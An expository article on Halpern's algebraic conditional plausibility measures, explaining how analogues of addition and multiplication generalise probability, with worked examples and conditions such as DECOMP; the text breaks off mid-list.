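# Algebraic Conditional Plausibility Measures: Addition and Multiplication for Uncertainty Without Probability

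## What do addition and multiplication do in the probability calculus?

An algebraic conditional plausibility measure represents uncertainty much as probability does, but its values need not be numbers. It gives the plausibility of one event given another. A sum combines the plausibilities of mutually exclusive events, and a product combines the plausibility of one event with that of a second event given the first, which yields the plausibility of both. In ordinary probability these operations are addition and multiplication. In other systems they can be different operations, such as taking the smaller of two numbers.

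The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave the general definition of algebraic conditional plausibility measures in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks*. He was asking what a representation of uncertainty needs in order to be drawn as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts bear directly on which others. He found that counterparts of + and × are enough. Adnan Darwiche and Matthew Ginsberg had already put an algebra on uncertainty in 1992, as had Emil Weydert in 1994. All of them, including Halpern, took probability as the model for these operations.

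### Worlds, events and a car that will not start

Formal work on uncertainty usually begins with a set W of possible worlds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a possible world is a complete specification of only those features that matter in the context. Suppose someone turns the key on a cold morning and cares only about whether the battery is flat (b) and whether the car fails to start (f). Then there are four worlds, one for each combination.

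An event is a set of worlds. For example, "the car fails to start" is the set of the two worlds in which it fails. The union of two events corresponds to "or", their intersection to "and", and the complement of an event to "not". The events under consideration must form an algebra, which means that the collection contains W as well as the unions and complements of its events. Two events are disjoint if they have no world in common.

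A probability measure P gives each event a number from 0 to 1. It gives 0 to the empty set ∅ and 1 to W, and for disjoint events U and V it satisfies P(U or V) = P(U) + P(V). The conditional probability of U given V, written P(U|V), is the share of V's probability that lies in worlds where U also holds:

P(U|V) = P(U and V) / P(V), provided that P(V) is not 0.

Multiplying both sides by P(V) turns this into a rule for "and": P(U and V) = P(U|V) × P(V).

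Suppose the driver supplies three probabilities. The battery is flat on one such morning in ten, so P(b) = 0.1. The car nearly always fails when the battery is flat (P(f|b) = 0.9) and rarely fails when it is sound (P(f|not b) = 0.01). These three numbers determine the probability of every world.

| World | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Battery flat, car fails | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Battery flat, car starts | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
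| Battery sound, car fails | 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Battery sound, car starts | 0.99 × 0.9 | 0.891 |

Multiplication produces each row, but the calculation also uses addition. The driver never said that a sound battery has probability 0.9; that figure follows because P(b) and P(not b) must add up to 1. In several of the alternatives to probability, the value of an event does not determine the value of its complement.

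How likely is it that the car fails at all? It can fail in two ways, and the driver can take them one at a time:

P(f) = P(f|b) × P(b) + P(f|not b) × P(not b) = 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.099.

This is reasoning by cases, and the formula is the law of total probability. It holds for any cases B₁, …, Bₙ that do not overlap and together cover W. Within each case, we multiply the probability of the event given the case by the probability of the case, and then we add the results across cases. *Plausibility Measures* (Friedman and Halpern, 1995) treats this calculation as a main example of what any substitute for probability ought to be able to imitate.

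The other task is updating. The driver turns the key, the car fails, and the question becomes how likely a flat battery is now. The probability of "b and f" factors in two ways, as P(f|b) × P(b) and as P(b|f) × P(f). Setting them equal and dividing by P(f) gives Bayes' rule:

P(b|f) = P(f|b) × P(b) / P(f) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91.

So the car's failure to start raises the probability of a flat battery from 0.1 to about 0.91. Multiplication gives the numerator, adding the two cases gives the denominator, and division undoes a multiplication. Conditioning rules out the two worlds in which the car starts and scales up the probabilities of the other two, 0.09 and 0.009, by the same factor so that they add up to 1. A flat battery therefore remains ten times as likely as the other explanation.

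Addition and multiplication each apply only to certain pairs of probabilities. Probabilities can be added only when the events are disjoint. The probability that the battery is flat or the car fails is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, not 0.1 + 0.099, which counts the first world twice. In multiplication, one of the inputs must be a conditional probability. Multiplying P(b) by P(f) gives 0.0099, about a ninth of the true value of P(b and f). An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* points out that no function yields P(U and V) from P(U) and P(V) alone in every case. An abstract sum and product therefore only have to make sense for pairs of values that stand in the right relation.

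The two operations also reduce the number of probabilities that have to be specified. Four worlds make sixteen events, and addition recovers the probability of each event from the four figures in the table. Friedman and Halpern call this a kind of modularity. Multiplication recovers those four figures from the three that the driver gave, which describe things a driver or a mechanic might have an opinion about, such as how often batteries go flat and what a flat battery does.

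### Why look for anything other than probability?

One complaint about the probability calculus is that it requires more precise numbers than people can justify. Few drivers could say why P(f|not b) should be 0.01 rather than 0.02, yet the change lowers P(b|f) from 0.91 to 0.83. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of how likely it is that the Earth's surface will have warmed by over four degrees on average by 2080. If 0.75 seems about right, it is hard to see what could favour it over 0.75001. George Boole had already called it "unphilosophical" to suppose that the strength of an expectation, as an emotion of the mind, could always have a number. John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, denied in 1921 that practical judgment could put a figure on the probability of every argument.

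Defenders of precise probability can answer that exact numbers are an ideal, which people fall short of only because they lack the computing power and the insight into their own minds. The philosopher Mark Kaplan thinks this is the wrong ideal, because someone who assigns an exact number to every hypothesis when the evidence is thin is being more precise than the evidence warrants. His objection seems strong for a climate forecast but weak for a coin tossed ten thousand times.

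A related complaint is that probability makes every two events comparable, so that either one is more likely or they are equally likely. Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two things, which means judging them equal, from being undecided, which means making no judgment. A practical test is to improve one of two bets slightly, which should break the tie if the person judged them exactly equal but may change nothing if the person cannot compare them.

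Daniel Ellsberg's urn example challenges this more strongly. The urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Write r, b and y for the probabilities of the three colours. The first preference requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. Additivity makes the two preferences inconsistent because it allows y to cancel from both sides. The case is suggestive but not decisive. Some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than its reputation suggests, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it without giving up precise probabilities, by proposing that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds.

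The last difficulty is internal to the calculus, which does not cover the case in which someone learns that a belief held with probability 1 was false. Suppose the driver had a new battery fitted yesterday and is certain that it is fine, so that P(b) = 0. If a tester then shows that the battery is flat, the formula for P(f|b) gives 0/0, and the driver has no rule for updating. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, notes that events of probability 0 are critical to the analysis of strategic reasoning in game theory, though he concedes that they may seem a marginal concern. Wolfgang Spohn, in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, found the same gap in theories of plain belief, where a person either believes something or does not. He regarded the situation as quite ordinary, since people often find out that they were wrong and usually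 rearrange their beliefs without much trouble.

This difficulty alone is no reason to give up numbers between 0 and 1. Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti took conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division, so P(U|V) can exist even where P(V) is 0. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) describes how William Harper used Popper's functions to allow people to revise previously accepted evidence. Other repairs add infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number, or a second probability measure to use when something happens that the first gave probability 0. Spohn, following Harper, objected that Popper's functions determine what to believe after one surprise but not after the next. Halpern still followed Popper and took the conditional form as basic in his plausibility measures.

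### Plausibility measures and four rivals to probability

Friedman and Halpern approached these alternatives by first removing nearly everything from probability and then putting structure back only as they needed it. What remains at the start is a plausibility measure, a function Pl that sends each event to a value in some set D. The set has a least element ⊥ and a greatest element ⊤, which play the parts of 0 and 1. In Halpern's numbering, Pl must satisfy three conditions:

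- Pl1. Pl(∅) = ⊥.
- Pl2. Pl(W) = ⊤.
- Pl3. If U is a subset of V, then Pl(U) ≤ Pl(V).

The relation ≤ on D is a partial order. Every value is ≤ itself; if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z; and if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y. Two values need not be comparable. Pl3 requires "the car fails" to be at least as plausible as "the car fails and the battery is flat". It does not determine how "the battery is flat" compares with "the battery is sound and the car fails", and a plausibility measure may leave those two incomparable.

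Even Pl3 excludes some functions. Friedman and Halpern give the example of a function that measures how happy a person would be to learn only that the true world lies in a given set. The person might be happier to learn that the world is w than that it is either w or some other world, in which case the larger set gets the lower value. Pl3 is hard to dispute as a condition on uncertainty, though, and the more common criticism is that the conditions, which at this stage define no sum or product, demand too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting theory of knowledge "very thin", but grants that Halpern meant it as a framework for studying more specific accounts and not as a complete theory.

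Four kinds of plausibility measure come up constantly in this literature.

A ranking function κ, which Spohn invented, gives each world a degree of disbelief that is either a whole number or ∞. The rank of an event is the smallest rank among its worlds, with κ(W) = 0 and κ(∅) = ∞. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn explain in *Ranking Theory* that rank 0 means only that a person does not disbelieve the event. Its complement may also have rank 0, in which case the person suspends judgment. Larger ranks mean less plausible events, so the plausibility order reverses the usual order of numbers. Spohn compared the worlds in an event to a team, which counts for the total weight of its members in probability theory but does as well as its best member in a ranking.

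A possibility measure Poss takes values from 0 to 1, as probability does, but replaces addition with the maximum. It has Poss(∅) = 0 and Poss(W) = 1, and the possibility of an event is the highest value among its worlds (or, if the event has infinitely many worlds and no highest value, the smallest number that none of them exceeds). The theory grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree.

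A set of probability measures can represent the beliefs of a person who will not settle on one measure. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any measure in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest (strictly, the infimum and supremum). These two numbers can lose information. Suppose that three mechanics give "flat battery" the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and "empty tank" 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Both events have lower probability 0.1 and upper probability 0.4, but no mechanic thinks a flat battery is more likely than an empty tank, and the second thinks it is less likely. Halpern therefore uses the whole list as the plausibility value, and counts one list as ≤ another when each of its entries is ≤ the corresponding entry in the other. Such lists are often incomparable, which is one reason D has only a partial order.

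A belief function Bel, from the theory of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of worlds instead of single worlds. Bel(U) is the sum of the masses on all subsets of U, so it measures how much of the evidence supports U outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a misshapen ancient coin about which a person knows only that it will not land on its edge. All the mass then goes to the set {heads, tails}, so Bel(heads) and Bel(tails) are both 0, while Bel(heads or tails) is 1. For a coin the person knows to be fair, Bel(heads) and Bel(tails) are both 0.5. A single probability measure that treats the two sides of the ancient coin alike also gives each side 0.5.

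Dempster-Shafer theory uses the term "plausibility function" more narrowly, for one function derived from Bel. The plausibility of U in this sense is 1 − Bel(not U), the share of the evidence that is compatible with U. For the ancient coin, it gives heads the value 1, where Bel gives 0. Both functions satisfy Pl1 to Pl3, so both are plausibility measures. Friedman and Halpern say that plausibility functions and plausibility measures have no further connection, and blame the overlap in names on a shortage of words for uncertainty.

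## What must a sum and a product of plausibilities satisfy?

A plausibility measure that satisfies only Pl1 to Pl3 can order events, but it gives no way to calculate one plausibility from others. Suppose the driver knows how plausible a flat battery is, and how plausible it is that the car fails if the battery is flat. Pl1 to Pl3 don't determine how plausible it is that the battery is flat and the car fails. Halpern therefore first specifies how conditional plausibility behaves, then requires a sum and a product that fit it.

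### Conditioning without division

Halpern writes Pl(U|V) for the plausibility of U given V. He takes conditional plausibility as basic, as Popper did conditional probability. Popper's product rule, P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C), is one of the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Popper Functions*. It constrains conditional probabilities without defining them. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017), which covers networks whose probabilities may be only partly specified, also treats its basic equation as a constraint on conditional probabilities, which avoids dividing by zero.

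Not every event has to be available as a condition. Halpern writes F for the collection of all events and F′ for those that one may condition on. The two form what he calls a Popper algebra if they meet these requirements:

- Acc1. F is an algebra over W.
- Acc2. F′ is a non-empty part of F.
- Acc3. If V is in F′ and V is a subset of the event V′, then V′ is in F′ as well.

Acc3 means that a driver who can suppose the battery is flat can also suppose the weaker claim that the battery is flat or the tank is empty. Since W contains every event, W is in F′ by Acc2 and Acc3, so Pl(U) can serve as shorthand for Pl(U|W).

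One more requirement ties F′ to the plausibility values. Halpern calls a conditional plausibility measure acceptable if it also satisfies Acc4:

- Acc4. If V is in F′ and Pl(U|V) is not ⊥, then "U and V" is in F′.

So a person must be able to condition on any event they consider at all plausible. This excludes some natural proposals. Suppose one mechanic gives a flat battery probability 0, another gives it 0.5, and we take the list (0, 0.5) as its plausibility. A cautious rule might allow conditioning only on events to which both mechanics give positive probability. That rule breaks Acc4, because it forbids conditioning on the flat battery even though (0, 0.5) lies above the least value, (0, 0). Halpern regards Acc3 and Acc4 as substantial assumptions and leaves open how far one could weaken them.

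The conditional plausibility measure itself has to satisfy four conditions for every V in F′:

- CPl1. Pl(∅|V) = ⊥.
- CPl2. Pl(W|V) = ⊤.
- CPl3. If U is a subset of U′, then Pl(U|V) ≤ Pl(U′|V).
- CPl4. Pl(U|V) = Pl(U and V|V).

CPl1 to CPl3 are the conditional versions of Pl1 to Pl3. CPl4 means that once V is given, only the part of U inside V matters. With CPl2, it yields Pl(V|V) = Pl(W|V) = ⊤, so every event is fully plausible given itself. CPl4 also keeps the empty set out of F′, except in the degenerate case where ⊥ = ⊤. If ∅ were in F′, CPl2 would make Pl(W|∅) equal to ⊤, while CPl4 and CPl1 would make it ⊥.

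The values of ⊥ and ⊤ are the same for every condition V. In 1995, Friedman and Halpern gave each V its own plausibility space, so the least and greatest values could differ from one condition to another. Halpern's later version puts all conditional plausibilities on one scale. A product needs this because it combines plausibilities conditioned on different events.

### Coherence and standard spaces

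None of CPl1 to CPl4 relates the plausibilities given V to those before V was known. Friedman and Halpern had a condition for this, which Halpern restates as CPl5 and calls coherence:

- CPl5. If "V and V′" is in F′, then Pl(U|V and V′) ≤ Pl(U′|V and V′) exactly when Pl(U and V|V′) ≤ Pl(U′ and V|V′).

V′ can represent what a person already knows, and V what the person learns next. Learning V rules out the worlds outside V, and CPl5 requires that it not change the plausibility order of the events inside V. Conditioning in probability also preserves ratios, but CPl5 does not require this, since ratios may have no meaning for other kinds of value.

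An example from Halpern shows that CPl5 does not follow from CPl1 to CPl4. There are three worlds, a, b and c, and two probability measures. The first assigns probability 1 to c. The second assigns 2/3 to a, 1/3 to b and 0 to c. The lower probabilities of a and b are both 0. Now suppose we learn that c is false. One common definition of conditional lower probability drops any measure that gave this information probability 0, which leaves only the second measure. The lower probabilities of a and b become 2/3 and 1/3, so they are no longer equal. This definition satisfies CPl1 to CPl4 but violates CPl5.

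CPl5 follows from the algebraic conditions if the space is standard and meets one other requirement. Halpern does not include it in his definition. A space is standard if the events one can condition on are exactly those whose plausibility is not ⊥. Ordinary probability with conditioning by division is standard, since one can divide by P(V) whenever it is not 0.

The driver who fitted a new battery yesterday could use a space that is not standard, setting P(b) = 0 but keeping P(f|b) = 0.9 as a separate judgment about what a flat battery would do. Then b is a permissible condition although its plausibility is ⊥. Halpern gives a smaller example with two worlds, where the second has probability 0 but probability 1 given itself, and he notes that the example satisfies all his algebraic conditions.

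Such a measure has to take conditional plausibility as basic. In the conference version of his paper, Halpern states that if some fixed function g computes Pl(U|V) from Pl(U and V) and Pl(V), and the space is acceptable, then the space must be standard (again provided that ⊥ and ⊤ differ). If V were a permissible condition with Pl(V) = ⊥, then g(⊥, ⊥) would have to equal both Pl(V|V), which is ⊤, and Pl(∅|V), which is ⊥. Conversely, Acc4 makes every event above ⊥ a permissible condition.

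### The four algebraic conditions

A conditional plausibility measure is algebraic, in Halpern's sense, if it is acceptable and there are two functions ⊕ and ⊗, each of which takes a pair of values in D to a value in D, such that these conditions hold:

- Alg1. If U and U′ are disjoint and V is in F′, then Pl(U or U′|V) = Pl(U|V) ⊕ Pl(U′|V).
- Alg2. If "V and V′" is in F′, then Pl(U and V|V′) = Pl(U|V and V′) ⊗ Pl(V|V′).
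- Alg3. For meaningful combinations, a ⊗ (b₁ ⊕ … ⊕ bₙ) = (a ⊗ b₁) ⊕ … ⊕ (a ⊗ bₙ).
- Alg4. For meaningful combinations, if a ⊗ c ≤ b ⊗ c and c is not ⊥, then a ≤ b.

Alg1 corresponds to adding the probabilities of disjoint events. It requires that the same function give the plausibility of "U or U′" from the plausibilities of U and U′, for all disjoint events U and U′ and every condition V. A longer sum can be grouped in any way if its values come from pairwise disjoint events under one condition, because every grouping gives the plausibility of the same union.

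Alg2 is Popper's product rule with ⊗ in place of multiplication. In the car example with V′ = W, it becomes Pl(f and b) = Pl(f|b) ⊗ Pl(b). The left-hand factor is the plausibility given the extra event, and the right-hand factor is the plausibility of that event. Halpern does not require ⊗ to be commutative, so the order can matter. Halpern and Hitchcock give a simpler form of the rule for nested events in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013). If U lies inside V and V lies inside V′, then Pl(U|V′) = Pl(U|V) ⊗ Pl(V|V′), so combining Pl(U|V) with Pl(V|V′) gives the plausibility of U under the wider condition V′.

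Alg3 is distributivity, which allows taking a common factor out of a sum. Alg4 is cancellation, which allows removing the same factor from both sides of a comparison. Cancellation is the closest thing in the definition to division, but it provides no operation for computing a quotient.

A combination is meaningful if events give rise to it. The meaningful combinations for ⊕ are the tuples (Pl(U₁|V), …, Pl(Uₙ|V)) with U₁, …, Uₙ pairwise disjoint and V in F′. Halpern calls the set of these tuples Dom(⊕). The meaningful combinations for ⊗ are the pairs (Pl(U|V and V′), Pl(V|V′)) with "V and V′" in F′, and these pairs make up Dom(⊗). Alg3 applies only if every sum and product in the equation is meaningful, and Alg4 applies only if both (a, c) and (b, c) are in Dom(⊗).

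The conference version of the definition used only pairs in Dom(⊕) and distributed ⊗ over two terms at a time. The later version allows sums of any finite length and is slightly stronger, because a value a may multiply meaningfully with the whole sum b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃ but not with b₁ ⊕ b₂. In that case, the three-term equation cannot be derived by applying two-term distributivity repeatedly.

### What would be lost without the restriction

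It would be tidier to require Alg3 and Alg4 for all values in D, but ordinary probability would then fail. Its values stop at 1, so Halpern's ⊕ has to be total without leaving the scale, which he achieves by setting a ⊕ b = min(1, a + b). (His proof of Proposition 3.2 in the journal version prints max(1, a + b), which would make 0.2 ⊕ 0.3 equal to 1. The conference version has the correct min.)

Distributivity fails when a = 0.5 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.8, because 0.5 × (0.8 ⊕ 0.8) = 0.5 × min(1, 1.6) = 0.5, whereas 0.4 ⊕ 0.4 = 0.8. Changing the value of 0.8 ⊕ 0.8 wouldn't help, because it would have to be 1.6, which is greater than 1. This failure does no harm in practice because no two disjoint events can each have probability 0.8.

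Halpern calls cancellation without the restriction Alg4′. It holds for probability but fails for one of the usual definitions of conditional possibility, in which the product is the minimum. For example, min(0.7, 0.3) = min(0.5, 0.3), although 0.7 is greater than 0.5. But neither pair can arise from events, because a conditional possibility of this kind is always either 1 or lower than the possibility of its condition. Halpern's representation of sets of probability measures needs the restriction for both Alg3 and Alg4.

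Halpern and Hitchcock give a more extreme case in their study of judgments about what caused what. These judgments depend partly on how normal different possible worlds are, and two worlds may be incomparable in normality. An event U counts as at least as normal as an event V if, for every world in V, there is a world in U that is at least as normal. Apart from ⊥ and ⊤, the plausibility of U given V is then little more than a label for the pair U and V, with equally normal events treated as the same. Two of these labels are comparable only if they have the same condition.

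If two such labels belong to "U given V" and "V given V′", and the events are nested, Alg2 requires their product to be the label for "U given V′". Nothing determines the product of two unrelated labels, and Halpern and Hitchcock do not need one, because they define the operations only on Dom(⊕) and Dom(⊗). They call the restriction of Alg3 and Alg4 to these domains critical to the construction.

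The argument for the restriction is that ⊕ and ⊗ exist to compute the plausibilities of unions and intersections, so their behaviour elsewhere doesn't matter. This seems right for reasoning about one given measure. But the restriction makes ⊕ and ⊗ less like ordinary arithmetic, because rearranging an expression requires checking that each intermediate combination is meaningful, which depends on the measure as well as the set of values. Halpern's own proofs include several lines of such checks. He also needs further conditions on the set of values to build a measure from the numbers in a network, rather than analyse one that already exists.

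### Zero, one and reasoning by cases

The symbols ⊥ and ⊤ have so far been only the ends of an order. The algebraic conditions make them behave like 0 and 1. Let d be any value that the measure takes, say d = Pl(U|V). Since U and ∅ are disjoint, Alg1 gives

d = Pl(U or ∅|V) = Pl(U|V) ⊕ Pl(∅|V) = d ⊕ ⊥.

For the product, CPl4 and Alg2 give

d = Pl(U and V|V) = Pl(U|V) ⊗ Pl(V|V) = d ⊗ ⊤.

So adding ⊥ changes nothing, and neither does multiplying by ⊤ on the right. Multiplying on the left requires conditioning on "U and V", which Acc4 permits if d is not ⊥. Given "U and V", U has plausibility ⊤, so ⊤ ⊗ d = d, and the empty set has plausibility ⊥, so ⊥ ⊗ d = ⊥.

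The remaining case is a product whose right-hand factor is ⊥, as when the driver with the new battery multiplies P(f|b) = 0.9 by P(b) = 0. By CPl3, the plausibility of "U and V" cannot exceed that of V, so if V has plausibility ⊥, then so does "U and V". Hence d ⊗ ⊥ = ⊥ whenever the combination is meaningful. In a standard space this combination never arises from events, because a condition with plausibility ⊥ is not permissible there.

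Reasoning by cases now carries over. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be events that do not overlap and together cover W, and let Y be a permissible condition. Halpern derives the plausibility of X given Y as follows.

1. The events "X and A₁", …, "X and Aₙ" are disjoint and make up X. By Alg1, Pl(X|Y) is the ⊕-sum of the values Pl(X and Aᵢ|Y).
2. Some of the events "Aᵢ and Y" may not be permissible conditions. For those, Acc4 gives Pl(Aᵢ|Y) = ⊥, and CPl3 then gives Pl(X and Aᵢ|Y) = ⊥. Adding ⊥ changes nothing, so these cases can be left out.
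3. For each remaining case, Alg2 gives Pl(X and Aᵢ|Y) = Pl(X|Aᵢ and Y) ⊗ Pl(Aᵢ|Y).

The result is the counterpart of the law of total probability:

Pl(X|Y) = ⊕ᵢ Pl(X|Aᵢ and Y) ⊗ Pl(Aᵢ|Y), where i runs over the cases for which "Aᵢ and Y" is in F′.

For the driver who is certain of the new battery, the formula gives P(f) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The judgment about flat batteries doesn't affect the total, but the driver can still use it if the battery turns out to be flat.

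The derivation uses neither distributivity nor cancellation. Distributivity becomes necessary when X is equally plausible in every case. Suppose Pl(X|Aᵢ and Y) = a for every i in the sum. One would expect the plausibility of X given Y to be a as well, since it makes no difference which case holds. Alg3 delivers this by taking a out of the sum:

Pl(X|Y) = ⊕ᵢ (a ⊗ Pl(Aᵢ|Y)) = a ⊗ (⊕ᵢ Pl(Aᵢ|Y)) = a ⊗ ⊤ = a.

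The sum in the middle is ⊤ because the cases together cover W and the omitted ones have plausibility ⊥. Halpern uses this step in proving that conditional independence obeys its familiar laws for every algebraic measure.

### Bayes' rule with cancellation in place of division

Let H be a hypothesis, E some evidence and Y what a person already knows, and suppose that both "E and Y" and "H and Y" are permissible conditions. Alg2 factors the plausibility of "H and E" in two ways, just as multiplication did for the flat battery:

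Pl(H|E and Y) ⊗ Pl(E|Y) = Pl(H and E|Y) = Pl(E|H and Y) ⊗ Pl(H|Y).

In probability, the next step is to divide by P(E|Y). A general set D has no division, but Alg4 ensures that the equation has at most one solution when Pl(E|Y) is not ⊥. Suppose x and x′ both satisfy it in place of Pl(H|E and Y), and each forms a meaningful combination with Pl(E|Y). Then x ⊗ Pl(E|Y) = x′ ⊗ Pl(E|Y), and cancellation gives x ≤ x′ and x′ ≤ x, so x = x′. The right-hand side therefore determines the plausibility of H after the evidence, although the definition gives no procedure for finding it.

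As with Bayes' rule for probabilities, if Pl(H|Y) = ⊥, no evidence with a plausibility above ⊥ can raise the plausibility of H. By CPl3, the plausibility of "H and E" given Y is ⊥, so Pl(H|E and Y) ⊗ Pl(E|Y) equals ⊥ ⊗ Pl(E|Y), and cancelling leaves Pl(H|E and Y) = ⊥. Only evidence that had plausibility ⊥ can raise the plausibility of H above ⊥, and only in a space that is not standard. The equation then doesn't determine the new plausibility. For the driver with the new battery, it reads P(f|b) × 0 = P(b|f) × P(f), which is true whatever value P(f|b) has, so the driver has to supply that value directly.

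### When coherence follows

Cancellation also yields CPl5 if the space is standard and ⊗ is monotonic, meaning that increasing either factor never lowers the product. Let a be Pl(U|V and V′), a′ be Pl(U′|V and V′) and c be Pl(V|V′). By Alg2, the plausibilities of "U and V" and "U′ and V" given V′ are a ⊗ c and a′ ⊗ c. CPl5 then means that a ≤ a′ exactly when a ⊗ c ≤ a′ ⊗ c.

From left to right, this is monotonicity. From right to left, it is Alg4, provided that c is not ⊥, and here Halpern uses standardness. Since "V and V′" is a permissible condition, its plausibility is not ⊥, and neither is that of the larger event V′. By Alg2, Pl(V and V′) = c ⊗ Pl(V′). If c were ⊥, the product would be ⊥ too, which contradicts the starting point. (Halpern's printed proof of this half begins with < where it needs ≤, so that it also covers ties.)

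A person can therefore compare two hypotheses, H and H′, after seeing evidence E without anything like division. H′ is at least as plausible as H given E exactly when Pl(E|H) ⊗ Pl(H) ≤ Pl(E|H′) ⊗ Pl(H′), as long as all the conditions are permissible.

The driver with the new battery shows why standardness matters. Before the test, "flat battery and the car fails" and "flat battery and the car starts" both have probability 0. After a tester shows that the battery is flat, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. CPl5 would require them to stay equal. More generally, if V has plausibility ⊥, so does every subset of V, and CPl5 makes all events equally plausible given V, including V itself and the empty set. Friedman and Halpern's 1995 version allowed this because each condition had its own scale, and the scale for such a V could have a single value. Halpern uses one scale for all conditions, so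 ⊤ would equal ⊥.

So CPl5, as stated, is incompatible with Popper's way of learning something that previously had probability 0. A weaker form of coherence still holds for every algebraic measure. If "U and V" was strictly less plausible than "U′ and V" before a person learned V, then V's plausibility was not ⊥, and by cancellation U is strictly less plausible than U′ afterwards. Learning something that had plausibility ⊥ can make one of two equally plausible events more plausible than the other, but it cannot reverse a strict comparison.

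## When does an ordering of events make a sum and a product exist?

Halpern's definition requires ⊕ and ⊗ to exist, but gives no test for whether a particular measure has them. Friedman and Halpern had looked for such a test in 1995. They proved that a sum and a product with certain properties exist exactly when the measure meets conditions that depend only on which events are at least as plausible as which others.

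### From comparisons to a sum

The condition for a sum is called DECOMP, and a measure that satisfies it is decomposable:

- DECOMP. Suppose that U and V are disjoint, and that U′ and V′ are disjoint. If Pl(U) ≤ Pl(U′) and Pl(V) ≤ Pl(V′), then Pl(U or V) ≤ Pl(U′ or V′).

If we replace each of two disjoint events with one that is at least as plausible, and the replacements are also disjoint, the union cannot become less plausible.

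We can get a function from this by defining d ⊕ e as Pl(U or V), where U and V are disjoint events with plausibilities d and e. The definition would fail if another disjoint pair, U′ and V′, also had plausibilities d and e but a union with a different plausibility. DECOMP rules this out because applying it in both directions gives Pl(U or V) ≤ Pl(U′ or V′) and the reverse, so the two are equal.

The resulting sum is commutative, because "U or V" is the same event as "V or U". It is also monotonic, because monotonicity is DECOMP restated in terms of ⊕. As with Halpern's sum, d ⊕ ⊥ = d, and Pl3 gives d ⊕ ⊤ = ⊤. Conversely, a measure with such a sum satisfies DECOMP, by Friedman and Halpern's Theorem 3.2. If we only want ⊕ to exist, we can weaken DECOMP by replacing every ≤ with =, but then the sum may not be monotonic.

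DECOMP implies that if two disjoint events both have plausibility ⊥, then so does their union, since each event is exactly as plausible as the empty set. The belief function for the misshapen coin violates this rule, because Bel(heads) and Bel(tails) are both 0 while Bel(heads or tails) is 1. Belief functions therefore have no sum in general.

### A sum that depends on the grouping

Theorem 3.2 guarantees associativity of ⊕ only for values that come from pairwise disjoint events. Both (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c and a ⊕ (b ⊕ c) may be defined even if no three pairwise disjoint events have the values a, b and c, because each individual sum only needs to come from some disjoint pair.

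In the conference paper, Friedman and Halpern only outlined a counterexample, consisting of four pairs of disjoint events. Six worlds are enough to complete it. The worlds w₁, w₂, w₃, w₆, w₆′ and w₈ have weights 1, 2, 3, 6, 6 and 8, respectively. The plausibility of an event is its total weight, except that {w₁, w₆, w₆′} has plausibility 13.5 instead of 13.

| One event | Another, disjoint from it | Their union | Sum |
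|---|---|---|---|
| {w₃} | {w₁, w₈} | {w₁, w₃, w₈} | 3 ⊕ 9 = 12 |
| {w₆, w₆′} | {w₁} | {w₁, w₆, w₆′} | 12 ⊕ 1 = 13.5 |
| {w₃, w₆} | {w₁} | {w₁, w₃, w₆} | 9 ⊕ 1 = 10 |
| {w₃} | {w₂, w₈} | {w₂, w₃, w₈} | 3 ⊕ 10 = 13 |

So (3 ⊕ 9) ⊕ 1 is 13.5, while 3 ⊕ (9 ⊕ 1) is 13.

The measure still satisfies DECOMP. All the weights are whole numbers, so raising one value by half a unit cannot change a comparison between events whose weights differ. It could only affect the comparison with {w₂, w₃, w₈}, the only other event that weighs 13. DECOMP would force the two events to be equally plausible if we could split both into parts with matching weights. We can't, because the parts of {w₁, w₆, w₆′} weigh 1, 6, 7 or 12, and those of {w₂, w₃, w₈} weigh 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 or 11.

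The example also does not contradict Theorem 3.2, because no three pairwise disjoint events have the values 3, 9 and 1. Only {w₁} has the value 1. Among events that exclude w₁, only {w₃} has the value 3. The remaining worlds all have even weights, so no event formed from them has the value 9.

Darwiche and Ginsberg's *A Symbolic Generalization* (1992) stated that their sum is associative, without limiting the claim to values from disjoint events. Friedman and Halpern call this incorrect, though they note that Darwiche elsewhere claimed it only for "meaningful sums". Terrence Fine had already argued in his 1973 book *Theories of Probability* that the sum is associative because the union of sets is. Friedman and Halpern also reject that argument, but their counterexample does not apply to Fine's framework because his assumptions differ from theirs. They left open whether his conclusion is true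 there.

Examples like this one look contrived, and the sums used for probabilities, ranks and possibilities are all associative. Friedman and Halpern mention a "somewhat ugly" extra condition that would guarantee associativity, but doubt that anyone would need it in practice.

### From conditional comparisons to a product

A product combines plausibilities that have different conditions, so DECOMP is not enough for it. Friedman and Halpern use three conditions on conditional plausibility. C1 is the coherence condition that Halpern later called CPl5. The other two compare plausibilities across conditions, which requires putting them on a common scale:

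- C2. If Pl(U|V and X) ≤ Pl(U′|V′ and X′) and Pl(V|X) ≤ Pl(V′|X′), then Pl(U and V|X) ≤ Pl(U′ and V′|X′).
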